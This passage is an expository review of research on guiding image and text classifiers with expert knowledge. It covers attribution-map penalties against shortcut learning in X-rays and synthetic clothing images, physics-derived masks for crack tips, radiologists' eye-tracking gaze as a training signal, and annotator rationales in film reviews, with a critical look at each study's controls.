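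- The right-for-the-right-reasons loss penalises gradients outside the mask, as in the previous section.
- GradMask also penalises gradients outside the mask, but takes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. In the earlier logistic example, with a weight of 2 on the forbidden input, this gradient has size 2 at every probability, so the penalty does not vanish when the model is undecided.

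To score each map, they kept as many of its strongest pixels as the mask contains, then divided the area shared with the mask by the total area the two cover. If the mask has 100 pixels and 50 of the map's top 100 fall inside it, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the mask. Pixels picked at random would score about 0.33 against a mask covering half the image, but only 0.05 against one covering a tenth, so the overlaps in the two tasks are not comparable.

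| Average of ten training runs | Hospital task, AUC | Hospital task, overlap | View task, AUC | View task, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, no planted shortcut | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Plain training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
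| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right-for-the-right-reasons loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The network clearly relied on the planted shortcuts. An AUC of 0.20 means that it usually ranked a healthy patient above a sick one, because the link between X-ray view and disease was now reversed. Planting a shortcut also lowered the maps' overlap with the expert's region, so the maps were at least somewhat sensitive to the change.

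They were much less useful for telling which correction had worked. In the view task, activation matching raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap, matching a network trained without the shortcut, but its AUC was no better than guessing. In the hospital task, activation matching and GradMask improved both measures, but training on masked images gave the highest AUC and a worse overlap than plain training. Across all the runs, overlap and AUC rose together on the crosses but not on the X-rays.

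The AUC gains in the hospital task are also small, from 0.03 to 0.07, while the AUC of plain training varied by about 0.05 from run to run. No method came near the 0.93 of a network trained without the shortcut.

Viviano and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed, as it was in the test. Someone with data from only one source can't do this. When they repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same skew as the training data, and set each penalty's weight to 1, some of the benefit remained in the hospital task. Plain training had an AUC of 0.64, GradMask 0.74 and masked images 0.78. In the view task there was none. Every method scored below 0.5, and activation matching, at 0.33, did worse than plain training, at 0.37. They advise choosing the penalty's strength on images from some other environment, which can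 be done without knowing what the shortcut is.

The mask may contribute little even to the big gain from activation matching in the view task. A later search over a wider range of penalty weights selected one of about 10⁻¹², at which the penalty should hardly matter. Yet the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. Viviano and colleagues suspect that a tiny weight still has a strong effect when the boxes are small. But the search also selected a learning rate (the size of each training step) nearly 600 times lower than the one for plain training, which could partly explain the result.

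Some of the methods hurt performance when there was no shortcut to correct. On pneumonia images without the planted link, activation matching lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 and adversarial matching lowered it to 0.65. Networks trained on masked images did no better than chance. GradMask and the right-for-the-right-reasons loss barely lowered the AUC, to 0.75.

The maps may fail to track accuracy for at least two reasons. Viviano and colleagues point out that a convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. A detector learned from the lungs can also respond to a shoulder, so the map may highlight the shoulder even if training gave the network no reason to use it. The mask may also contain the shortcut. When they averaged the pneumonia X-rays, the two views differed in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso, so a network can rely only on the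 area inside the radiologist's box and still use the view to make its prediction.

### Clothing with a patch, a background or a tint

With real X-rays, it is hard to know how much of the shortcut lies inside the mask. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built images that let them control this. They pasted small pictures of ten classes of clothing onto unrelated photographs, and the network had to name the garment. The mask was the exact outline of the garment.

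They then planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background photograph that went with each class, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. It matched the class as often in one test set as in training, but was random in the other, where it matched 10% of the time.

Dembinsky and colleagues tested four training objectives, which they took from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for systems that answer questions about pictures. Each objective adds one term to the usual classification loss:

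- *Sufficiency* shows the network a copy of the image with only the garment left and trains it to name the garment. The added term is the ordinary classification loss on that copy.
- *Uncertainty* shows it a copy with the garment removed. The added term measures how far the predicted probabilities are from 10% for each class.
- *Invariance* computes an attribution map from the input gradients and penalises the share of it that falls outside the garment.
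- *Alignment* adds 1 − cos(map, mask), where the cosine is 1 if the map has the same shape as the mask and 0 if they do not overlap.

Alignment is a stricter requirement than invariance. Suppose the map is spread evenly over a quarter of the garment, such as the collar and one sleeve, and is zero everywhere else. The invariance penalty is zero, but the cosine is only 0.5, so alignment pushes the network to spread its attribution over the whole garment. Ross and colleagues deliberately left this kind of requirement out of their loss.

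The four measures of success were separate from the objectives. Robustness was accuracy on the test set with the random shortcut. To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues made test images that contained only the garment or only the shortcut, and subtracted accuracy on the shortcut-only images from accuracy on the garment-only images. A positive difference means the network does better with the garment. Plausibility was mainly the share of attribution inside the garment, for maps from six attribution methods.

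They measured faithfulness by replacing pixels with an average value, 5% at a time, and noting when the predicted class changed. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly when its highest-ranked pixels are replaced first, and slowly when they are replaced last. The score is the gap between the two, with early steps weighted most heavily (the first of 20 steps has a weight of 1 and the tenth 0.17).

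Objectives that changed the images improved robustness most, while those that changed the maps mainly improved plausibility. The sufficiency objective raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and alignment raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 points. The uncertainty objective seldom helped.

Sufficiency worked best when the shortcut was strong and outside the garment, as with the corner patch or a background that matched the class 95% of the time. In those cases the network also relied more on the garment, so the accuracy and reliance results are consistent. With weak shortcuts, or none, no objective made much difference. Accuracy often fell on the test set that kept the shortcut, as it did with the sugar beet leaves.

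Most of the gain in plausibility appeared in maps based on gradients, which invariance and alignment act on during training. Occlusion maps, made by covering parts of the image and measuring how the output changes, showed smaller and less consistent improvements. If a network had switched from using the patch to using the garment, we would expect occlusion maps to show it too.

Faithfulness fell even when other measures improved. With the 95% background shortcut, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy and reliance but lowered the faithfulness score for all six attribution methods. With the 95% patch, using all four objectives together improved robustness, reliance and plausibility but again lowered faithfulness. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour did. They also note that a plain network's map can score very well, because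 it correctly shows that the network relies on the patch. A high faithfulness score is therefore a reason to look at the map, but it doesn't show that the network uses the right evidence.

One weakness of the study is how it chose the strength of each objective. The main text describes picking, from five candidates, the value that gave the highest accuracy on the test set with the random shortcut, while an appendix describes tuning on validation images. If the main text is right, all the reported gains are somewhat too high, since picking the best of five noisy results tends to overstate accuracy. This should affect the comparison between objectives less, because they all had the same advantage. Dembinsky and colleagues repeated the tests with a second kind of network, a pretrained vision transformer, and found the same pattern, though with less room for improvement.

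*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) found the same pattern in real X-rays. It guides the network separately for each diagnosis in an image, using the region marked for that diagnosis. This improved the location of the attributions but left predictive performance largely unchanged. The experiments still need repeated runs, because small differences in performance could be due to chance.

### Why a mask cannot remove a tint

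None of the four objectives reliably stopped the network from using the tint, and a better outline would not have helped. The tint covers every pixel, including those of the garment, so a copy with only the garment left is still tinted, and a network can pass the sufficiency test by predicting the class from the colour of a sleeve. Invariance also fails to rule out the tint, because it does not penalise attribution inside the outline, whether the network is using the garment's shape or its colour. Uncertainty discourages confident guesses from a tinted background alone, but does not stop the network from using the tint whenever there is a garment.

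Masks record only where the evidence is, so they can't separate good evidence from bad when both are in the same place, as they are here and were for the coloured digits in the previous section. Someone who knew about the tint could remove the shortcut by varying the colours at random during training, but an expert who was only asked to outline the garment has not told us that colour is irrelevant.

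Dembinsky and colleagues meant the tint to represent differences between scanners and hospitals, which often affect a whole image. That would help explain the X-ray results. If one hospital's images are slightly brighter or have more contrast, the difference also appears in the lungs, so a box around the lungs can't exclude it.

### Would the wrong mask do as well?

A gain in accuracy does not prove that the expert's knowledge produced it. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) showed this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* for systems that answer questions about pictures. Such systems often learn to guess from the question alone, for instance by giving the most common answer to questions that begin with certain words. In the standard test of this problem, the common answers differ between the training and test data. Two published methods had trained the systems to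 be more sensitive to the image regions that people considered important, and had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. Without guidance, accuracy was 40.1%. With the first method, it was 48.2% using the regions people had marked, 48.0% using those they had not marked, and 48.1% using random ones. The second method gave about 49% in every case. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, which suggests that the extra loss helped by disrupting the memorised link between questions and answers. A penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, without using any regions, reached 48.9%.

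Ying and colleagues designed *VisFIS* with this result in mind and included the same check. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, where the correct regions are known exactly, their four objectives together raised accuracy under shift from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random regions, accuracy fell to 33.3%. Hiding objects at random during training, without any masks, gave 39.1%, so about 2.3 of the 7 points can be gained without an expert, and the other 4.7 depend on having the correct regions.

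In Ying and colleagues' experiments, alignment was the best single objective, adding 4.8 points, while sufficiency added 4.1. This is almost the opposite of the clothing result. One possible reason is that the shortcut was in the wording of the question, so anything that made the system depend more on the right objects in the picture would have made it depend less on the question, whereas in the clothing images the shortcut and the garment were both in the picture. Another possible reason is that Ying and colleagues' system received a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and a map over a few dozen objects may be easier to steer than one over thousands of pixels.

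In their data, plausibility was only weakly correlated with accuracy across whole models (0.14). They also grouped 4 million individual predictions by how faithful the maps were. Among the most faithful maps, predictions were right about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with the human regions and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, agreement made almost no difference to accuracy. These are correlations, and an easy question might produce both a sensible map and a right answer, but they suggest that a plausible map is informative only if it is also faithful.

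Ying and colleagues tested whether measures of how much a model uses the right regions help predict its accuracy under shift. Across about 100 models, accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under shift. Adding the region measures did not improve the prediction (0.85).

Neither the X-ray experiments nor the clothing experiments included deliberately wrong masks. This matters less for sufficiency on clothing, because the separate test images show directly that the network came to rely on the garment. The X-ray experiments provide no such evidence, and some of their gains could have come from any disturbance that made the shortcut harder to learn.

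### Few labels and rough boxes

In medicine, the case for using expert-marked regions may be strongest when labels are scarce. In *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026) trained networks to distinguish three classes using one, three or five labelled examples of each. The network averages its internal representations of the examples in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. During training, an extra loss rewards overlap between the attribution map and the region a radiologist marked.

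| Accuracy (%), without guidance → with guidance | Chest X-rays, three findings | Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | Brain tumour MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example per class | 42.2 → 41.8 | 40.8 → 39.4 | 75.2 → 79.0 |
| 3 examples per class | 54.3 → 56.5 | 44.6 → 43.0 | 84.7 → 89.2 |
| 5 examples per class | 56.2 → 76.1 | 51.0 → 62.1 | 89.2 → 92.1 |

The 20-point gain on chest X-rays is the largest in the table, but it appears only with five examples per class. This is odd, because if regions make up for missing labels, they should help most with one example per class, and in that case they did not help on the X-rays at all. The number of examples also understates how much data the networks saw, because it covers only one round of training. Training consists of many rounds with newly drawn images, so the total may be far more than 15 labelled images.

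Wang and colleagues included a control with scrambled maps and conclude that it harmed the network. Accuracy did fall on the brain scans, from 89.2% to 84.2%, but on the chest X-rays it rose from 56.2% to 60.4%. About a fifth of the 20-point gain may therefore have nothing to do with where the radiologists drew their boxes. The rest looks like a real effect of the regions, but another inconsistency makes its size uncertain. In the experiments on the strength of the extra loss, the guided network reached 73.3% on the same X-rays with three examples per class, whereas the main comparison gives 56.5% as the best result for that setting.

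All the tests used images from the same collections as the training data, so they don't measure how well a network would perform at a new hospital. They do show that regions can help a network learn from few labels, which agrees with Pukdee and colleagues' theory.

Wang and colleagues also used the regions to choose which images to add to the training set, preferring those where the network was unsure or its map differed from the radiologist's region. With 680 brain scans chosen this way, accuracy was 76.9%, compared with 58.0% when scans were chosen at random. However, this comparison requires every candidate image to be marked beforehand. The method reduces the amount of training data needed, but would save radiologists' time only if their marks already existed.

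The regions on the chest X-rays were boxes, which are quicker to draw than outlines but include tissue unrelated to the disease. How much harm this does depends on the loss. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared several losses on photographs of everyday objects. The L1 loss adds up the differences between the map and the box, pixel by pixel. If a horse fills half its box, this loss penalizes a map that covers exactly the horse for leaving out the other half, which pushes the network to use the grass as well. The paper's own *energy loss* rewards only the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the box, so a map that covers just the horse gets a perfect score.

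To imitate careless annotation, Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%. This made the L1 loss's results markedly worse but hardly changed the energy loss's. Boxes on only 25 photographs, 1% of the training set, were enough to raise the share of attribution inside the objects by as much as 23 points, while the classification score fell by 0.3 points.

The test under shift used pictures of birds in which every training image shows a land bird on land or a water bird on water. Again, only 1% of the images had boxes. Accuracy on water birds shown on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. With two classes, 56% is only slightly better than chance. A rough box can therefore improve the map without removing most of the model's reliance on the shortcut.

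When the training and test photographs were alike, better maps usually came with slightly lower accuracy. Rao and colleagues explain that the surroundings are then useful evidence, and guidance takes some of it away. In the two-feature calculation, this loss was b².

### A mask from the equations for a crack

Guidance through attribution maps also worked well in one case where the mask came from physics. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained a network to find the tip of a growing crack in aluminium. Its input is a map of how far each point on the metal's surface has moved under load, measured by comparing photographs. Without this guidance, the network tended to follow the path of the crack, where the measurement often produces errors.

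The Williams series is a formula for the stress around a crack tip. Its leading term grows as 1/√r, where r is the distance from the tip, so the stress rises towards the tip. Talies and colleagues fitted the series to each measurement and marked the area where the stress was high. After 30 rounds of ordinary training, they added a loss that rewarded the network when its attribution map had the same shape as that area.

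They trained ten networks with each of several targets, including two deliberately misleading ones in the corners of the image. On specimens with a different shape and load, the networks guided by the stress mask marked a single connected spot as the crack tip in 94% of cases, compared with 86% without guidance and 78% and 85% with the misleading targets. So the physics in the stress mask mattered, and drawing the network away from the crack path was not enough.

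The measure is weak because a single spot in the wrong place counts as a success. Talies and colleagues had no labels for those specimens, so they could not check the positions. They did have labels for specimens like the training ones, and on these both versions of the physical target also gave more accurate outlines than no guidance.

The second version shows that a mask can hurt accuracy even when it comes from a correct formula. It used the same stress field, but let the target fade gradually instead of cutting it off at a threshold. On the new specimens it averaged 67%, well below the score without guidance, and results varied greatly between training runs. The formula was equally correct in both versions, but the gradual target also prescribes how strongly the network should respond at each point. The formula can't determine that, because it describes only the stress in the metal.

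Radiologists have no formula like the Williams series from which to compute a target map for pneumonia. Talies and colleagues remark that it is hard to find tasks where expert knowledge can be turned into a target map without someone marking the images by hand.

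## Where radiologists look: eye movements as a training signal

An eye tracker records each *fixation*, a short pause of the eyes in one place, while a radiologist reads an image as usual. The fixations can be turned into a map of the expert's knowledge. Because the radiologist doesn't have to draw or explain anything, gaze is the most direct record available of a tacit heuristic in use. Some of this skill is too fast to put into words. *Follow My Eye* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of mammograms in which radiologists located 57% of cancers within the first second.

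The record is also hard to interpret. A fixation shows only that the eyes stopped there, perhaps to rule something out or from habit, whereas a box drawn around a shadow on an X-ray records a judgment that the shadow matters. Before researchers can use gaze to guide training, they have to decide which fixations count and how much of the image around each one to include.

### Blacking out what the reader did not look at

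Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *GazeRIB*, black out the parts of a chest X-ray that a reader did not look at and train networks on what is left. For each fixation, their program first computes a radius in pixels:

r = 50 + (duration in milliseconds × pupil diameter in millimetres) / 10

It limits the duration to between 150 and 300 milliseconds and the pupil diameter to between 2.5 and 5 millimetres, so the radius ranges from just under 90 pixels to 200. The centre of the fixation gets a weight of 0.7 + 0.3h, where h is the share of the tracker's samples that fell on the displayed image. The weight falls linearly from the centre to zero at the radius r. For example, a 200-millisecond fixation with a 4-millimetre pupil has a radius of 130 pixels. If h is 1, a pixel 65 pixels from the centre gets a weight of 0.5.

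The program adds up the weights from all the fixations in one reading and caps the total at 1. It blurs the result twice to soften the edges and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the X-ray by this mask, pixel by pixel, so the places the reader looked at stay visible and the rest fades to black. Because of the 300-millisecond limit, a single two-second fixation leaves the same mark as one lasting a third of a second.

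Kittisut and colleagues start every network from weights learned on ordinary photographs and train it in two stages. They first train the whole network on the masked X-rays. They then replace the *head*, the last few layers, which turn the network's description of an image into a diagnosis. They train the new head on the original X-rays while keeping the rest of the network frozen. The finished network therefore takes whole images as input and doesn't need an eye tracker.

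The recordings came from an earlier study in which five radiologists and three residents (radiologists in training) graded lung disease on the same 80 X-rays up to nine times over about three months. Each reading gave a separate mask, so one reader supplied about 700 masked images and all eight supplied 5,685. Kittisut and colleagues trained networks to grade the disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe. They used seven architectures with ten random seeds each, for every choice of readers and for a baseline without gaze, which made 910 models. They used a fifth of another 2,897 X-rays from the same hospital system to decide when to stop training, and tested the models on the rest.

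### One reader or several

The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four grades, which counts a rare grade as much as a common one. Each grade's F1 combines the share of the network's assignments to that grade that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The table also gives AUC, as a percentage, on two outside collections where the task was only to distinguish normal X-rays from abnormal ones.

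| Whose gaze | Masked images | Macro F1, home hospitals | AUC, first outside collection | AUC, second outside collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (baseline) | 0 | 31.2 | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| One reader, average of eight | 680–720 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Three residents | 2,120 | +5.9 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Five radiologists | 3,565 | +5.4 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| Four radiologists and a resident | 3,541 | +5.3 | +2.4 | −0.6 |
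| All eight | 5,685 | +7.5 | +4.2 | +0.8 |

No single reader's gaze raised macro F1 significantly, although gaze from two readers raised AUC at the home hospitals. Every panel's gaze raised F1 significantly, and the three residents' gaze gave 73 to 80% of the gain from all eight readers, depending on the measure. It helped at least as much as the five radiologists' gaze, so extra experience did not obviously make gaze more useful. But there was only one panel of three, and the best average score, 38.6 out of 100, is still low.

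Using several readers may help because they look at different places. In readings without AI assistance, one reader's mask kept 20.6% of the image on average. The overlap between two readers' masks (shared area divided by total area) was 0.41. If the two masks are the same size, they share slightly less than 60% of their area. The masks of all eight readers together covered 45.1% of the image.

Nearly half of the masks came from readings in which an earlier AI model's output appeared beside the X-ray. In those readings, one reader's mask kept only 10.3% of the image, and two readers' masks overlapped less. The readers may have followed the model's suggestions or remembered the images, which they had already read several times. Kittisut and colleagues cropped the AI output out of the training images but acknowledge that it may have influenced where the readers looked. Some of what these networks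 learned from experts could have come indirectly from the earlier model.

Results from outside the home hospitals were mixed. On the first collection, drawn from a Spanish database and an international one, all four panels improved AUC. On the second, the American X-ray set MIMIC-Eye, no panel differed significantly from the baseline, and the single-reader models did worse. Kittisut and colleagues did not correct these tests for the number of comparisons, so the smaller differences are less certain than they look.

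The radiologist whose gaze helped most on the home hospital's X-rays, adding 3.8 points of F1, ranked last of the eight readers on both outside collections. Networks trained on this radiologist's gaze lost 1.6 points of AUC on one collection and 2.4 on the other, though only the second loss was significant. Across the eight readers, the gain on the home hospital's X-rays did not predict the gain on the outside collections. Some of this is probably noise, because the differences between readers are small. But a hospital that chose its best reader by testing on its own X-rays would have no reason to expect the same advantage at another hospital.

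### Was it the gaze?

The comparison with the baseline is not a fair test of gaze. Kittisut and colleagues trained only the head of the baseline networks, because retraining a whole network on 80 images risks overfitting. But they retrained the whole network in every gaze model, using masked copies of 80 images. They acknowledge that the gains combine the effects of gaze and this extra training. Retraining the whole baseline network on the same images without masks would have separated the two effects.

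The single-reader models help a little here, since they had the same two stages of training.

| Macro F1 | Baseline | One reader | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 32.5 | 33.8 | 47.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (convolutional) | 26.5 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| Swin (transformer) | 38.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| ViT (transformer) | 24.5 | 17.4 | 17.1 |

On EfficientNet-B0, one reader's gaze gave most of the gain, so retraining the whole network could explain much of it. On ResNet-18, one reader added little and eight added almost 15 points, which retraining alone can't easily explain. But eight readers also supply eight times as many masked images, which could account for the larger gain. Kittisut and colleagues argue against this because the five radiologists supplied 68% more images than the residents, yet their images gave a slightly smaller gain. That makes the number of images a less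 likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. A direct test would compare training on about 700 masked images drawn from all eight readers with training on 700 from one.

The vision transformer, ViT, did worse with gaze data, and its average recall with eight readers was 26%, when guessing would give 25%. Swin, the other transformer, had the best baseline of the seven models. Gaze data didn't improve its average result, and its results varied more than three times as much from run to run. Kittisut and colleagues suggest that 80 source images are too few for transformers. That is plausible, but we would also expect these results if retraining the whole network damaged what it had learned from photographs.

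The other missing control is a random mask, which matters because the wrong regions worked as well as the right ones in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments. Neither *GazeRIB* nor the studies of knees, mammograms, dictated reports and viewing order described below report a test with random masks. A stricter control would put each gaze mask on a different patient's X-ray. Radiologists spend most of their time on the lungs and heart whoever the patient is, so a borrowed mask would still hide the edges of the picture, where hospital markers appear. If borrowed masks worked equally well, a fixed outline of the chest could replace recorded gaze.

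Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) come closest to such a control in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*. They divided each image into 196 patches and kept only 49 of them for most of the network's layers, choosing the patches from either a radiologist's gaze or a network's attribution map. On mammograms, accuracy was 83.1% when they kept every patch and also 83.1% when they chose patches from the attribution map. It rose to 92.8% when they kept the 49 patches the radiologist looked at most. This suggests that the choice of patches matters and that hiding three-quarters of the image does not improve accuracy by itself.

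However, when they kept only a single square of 49 patches around the point with the most gaze, accuracy fell to 79.5%. The same recordings helped or harmed depending on how the program cut the mask. The test set was also small, at about 83 images (a fifth of their 416 samples), so the rise from 83.1% to 92.8% amounts to eight more correct answers. On their chest X-rays, the better gaze mask raised accuracy from 81.2% to 85.6% but left AUC almost unchanged, at 74.1% compared with 74.5%.

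### Gaze as a substitute for drawn boxes

Wang and colleagues used gaze to guide an attribution map directly. Two radiologists graded arthritis on knee X-rays from 0 to 4 while a tracker recorded their eyes, and pressed a key to give each grade. The program removed stretches in which the eyes were moving quickly in search of something, which raised the overlap between the gaze maps and hand-drawn boxes from 32% to 40%. Training then added this term to the usual loss:

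(1/2σ²) · D + log σ

where D is the average squared difference between the network's attribution map and the gaze map, and training also learns σ. If σ were fixed at 1, this would be an ordinary penalty for disagreement. A larger σ makes disagreement cost less, but log σ stops it from growing without limit. For a given D, the loss is lowest when σ² = D, so gaze maps that are hard to match count for less. This is meant to allow for noise and for differences between the two readers.

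With 200 training images, 100 of which had gaze maps, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 49.9% on the smallest of three networks. With 1,000 images, it rose from 60.4% to 62.8%. Recording gaze took 31 to 60% less time than drawing boxes, depending on the grade, and gave roughly similar accuracy.

More gaze data did not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues used 200 gaze maps instead of 100, the average error in the grade increased at all four training-set sizes they compared. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because their tables give different results for what appears to be the same network. With 1,000 images and 100 gaze maps, the network's accuracy is 64.9% in one comparison and 61.7% in another, a gap about as large as the gain they attribute to gaze.

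Radiologists may read a knee X-ray to answer one question, but a chest X-ray may show a dozen unrelated problems, and a gaze map of the whole reading mixes them together. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2022), in *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, separated them using the reports that radiologists dictated while looking at the images. When a report mentioned a collapsed lung, for example, the program collected the fixations from shortly before that sentence up to the mention. The network learned to find each abnormality where the radiologist had looked and, as an auxiliary task, to produce the gaze map for it.

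Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had gaze data for 1,724 training images and ordinary labels for another 187,519. Using gaze raised the overlap between the network's maps and ellipses drawn by radiologists from 0.201 to 0.256, but AUC barely changed (0.767 without gaze, 0.765 with it). Matching gaze to speech was essential, because with one gaze map for the whole reading the overlap was only 0.194. Adding Wang and colleagues' method brought no improvement. They suggest that gaze matters less when labels are plentiful, which fits the knee results and Pukdee and colleagues' theory.

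Training on drawn ellipses gave an overlap of 0.335, and training on just 15% of the ellipses worked as well as training on all the gaze data, so it took about seven X-rays with gaze to match one with ellipses. Collecting gaze would be inefficient if radiologists had to read the images specially, since it reduced the time needed by at most 60% in the knee study. It might be worthwhile if hospitals recorded gaze during routine work.

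Gaze did worst on findings that are judged by size. For an enlarged heart, the overlap was 0.386 without any marked regions, 0.379 with gaze and 0.747 with ellipses. A radiologist can probably judge the heart's size without looking along its whole outline by using peripheral vision, which an eye tracker doesn't record.

Some systems take gaze as an input alongside the image. If eye movements reveal what the radiologist concluded, part of the gain in accuracy may come from a person having already read that image. *FixationFormer* (2026) found that gaze alone could predict the diagnosis far better than chance on two of three datasets. On the third, gaze alone failed, and adding it to the image did not improve accuracy. In *GazeGNN* (2023), removing the gaze input lowered every score, but the network without it still beat most of the gaze-guided methods in the comparison. Gains over other published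 systems may therefore come more from the network than from the gaze.

### Learning the order of looking

A map of fixations doesn't show their order, which may be part of the skill. Radiologists often read a chest X-ray in a fixed sequence, from the airways to the lungs, heart and diaphragm, and compare a suspicious area with the same area on the other side. In *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) built GazeX to learn these habits. The model reads X-rays and writes text about them. They used 3,032 recordings of five radiologists' eye movements, from the same collection as Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues.

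Lee and colleagues built GazeX by training an existing model with 2 billion parameters on three extra tasks. In the first, the model is given a finding, such as fluid around the lung, and predicts where the radiologists looked. In the second, it learns from short videos that show the clusters of fixations one after another. In the third, it puts shuffled frames back in order. The researchers then trained GazeX further for particular uses.

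After the gaze training, the gaze positions GazeX predicted correlated at about 0.63 with the radiologists' own, both across and down the image. The original model, trained on boxes from the same gaze data, reached 0.44 across and 0.37 down. GazeX answered 65.1% of questions about X-rays correctly, more than any other model compared, including several much larger ones. Its reports scored 0.46 on an F1 measure of whether they mention the same diseases as the radiologists' reports. Removing any of the three tasks lowered the scores, and the two tasks that use the videos mattered most.

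Lee and colleagues report much closer agreement between readers than Kittisut and colleagues do, with an average similarity above 0.9 between different radiologists' maps. This is probably because Lee's group reduced each cluster of fixations to a smooth oval before comparing the maps, and broad ovals over the same lungs and heart will resemble each other. When they compared the paths of the eyes, the correlations were 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. Radiologists seem to agree more on which parts of the chest to examine than on exactly where and when to look.

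### Findings that gaze misses

Similarity to radiologists is good only where the radiologists are right. Lee and colleagues show that GazeX can mention a finding that one radiologist left out, but they counted a finding as real if most of the radiologists reported it, so the model could not get credit for finding something they all missed. Lee and colleagues have not yet measured whether GazeX helps radiologists miss fewer findings in practice.

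Researchers can use eye tracking to study what experts miss. In the 1970s, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians looking for lung nodules, small round growths that can be cancer, and divided the misses into three types. In a *search error*, the eyes never land on the nodule. In a *recognition error*, they land on it briefly and move on. In a *decision error*, they stay long enough for the clinician to notice the nodule, but the clinician dismisses it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* puts the threshold between recognition and decision errors at 600 milliseconds and reports that about 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

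These shares vary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that researchers have traditionally thought the three types about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. The time limit is also crude, since some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Even so, according to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer*, readers in one study looked for more than a second at 65% of the nodules they missed.

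A search error does the most damage to a gaze mask, because the mask blacks out the nodule. The label may still be correct, and the network then has to learn to predict disease from an image with the evidence removed. This could happen often with CT scans, which consist of many slices. Diagnostic Imaging reported a study in which radiologists searched only 26.7% of the lung tissue on average. The least thorough reader's gaze came near 86 of 157 nodules, so a mask made from that reading would have hidden the other 71. Several readers can cover areas that one of them misses, as the panels in *GazeRIB* did, but not areas they all habitually skip. The second stage of training uses the whole X-ray again, but it changes only the head, which can use only features that the frozen layers already compute.

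In recognition and decision errors, the reader looks at the nodule but doesn't report it, so the gaze may contain information that the verdict lacks. Whether a network can use this information depends on the label. If the label comes from the same reader, training teaches the network to focus on the nodule but classify the patient as healthy. If it comes from a biopsy or a later scan, the network could learn to recognise what the reader dismissed. The labels in *GazeRIB* and the knee study came from radiologists' grades, although such grades miss some of the causes of knee pain. None of these experiments tested whether gaze combined with an independently confirmed diagnosis can correct an expert's mistakes.

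## Marked passages in reviews and medical papers: learning from annotators' rationales

People can mark evidence in a text as they read it. A marked phrase is easier to interpret than a fixation because the annotator has decided that it matters. Marking is also easier than writing a rule, since the annotator only has to recognise good evidence in the current case.

### Film reviews with the reasons deleted

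Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with 2,000 film reviews, half of them favourable. One of the researchers went through 1,800 of the reviews, knowing which were favourable, and highlighted phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film. Each review had eight or nine highlights on average.

The classifier was a linear support vector machine. It gives each of 17,744 words a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and predicts a favourable verdict if the total is high enough. Let x represent the words in a review, w the weights, and y the verdict (1 if favourable, −1 if not). Ordinary training aims for

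y · (w·x) ≥ 1 − ξ

where ξ is the amount by which a review misses the target. For each highlighted phrase, a program also made a *contrast example* v, a copy of the review without that phrase. The classifier should be less sure of the verdict once the phrase has gone, so the new method adds the constraint

y · (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ′)

where μ is the required drop. Training then minimises ½‖w‖² + C·Σξ + C′·Σξ′. The first term keeps the weights small, and C and C′ set the cost of missing each kind of target.

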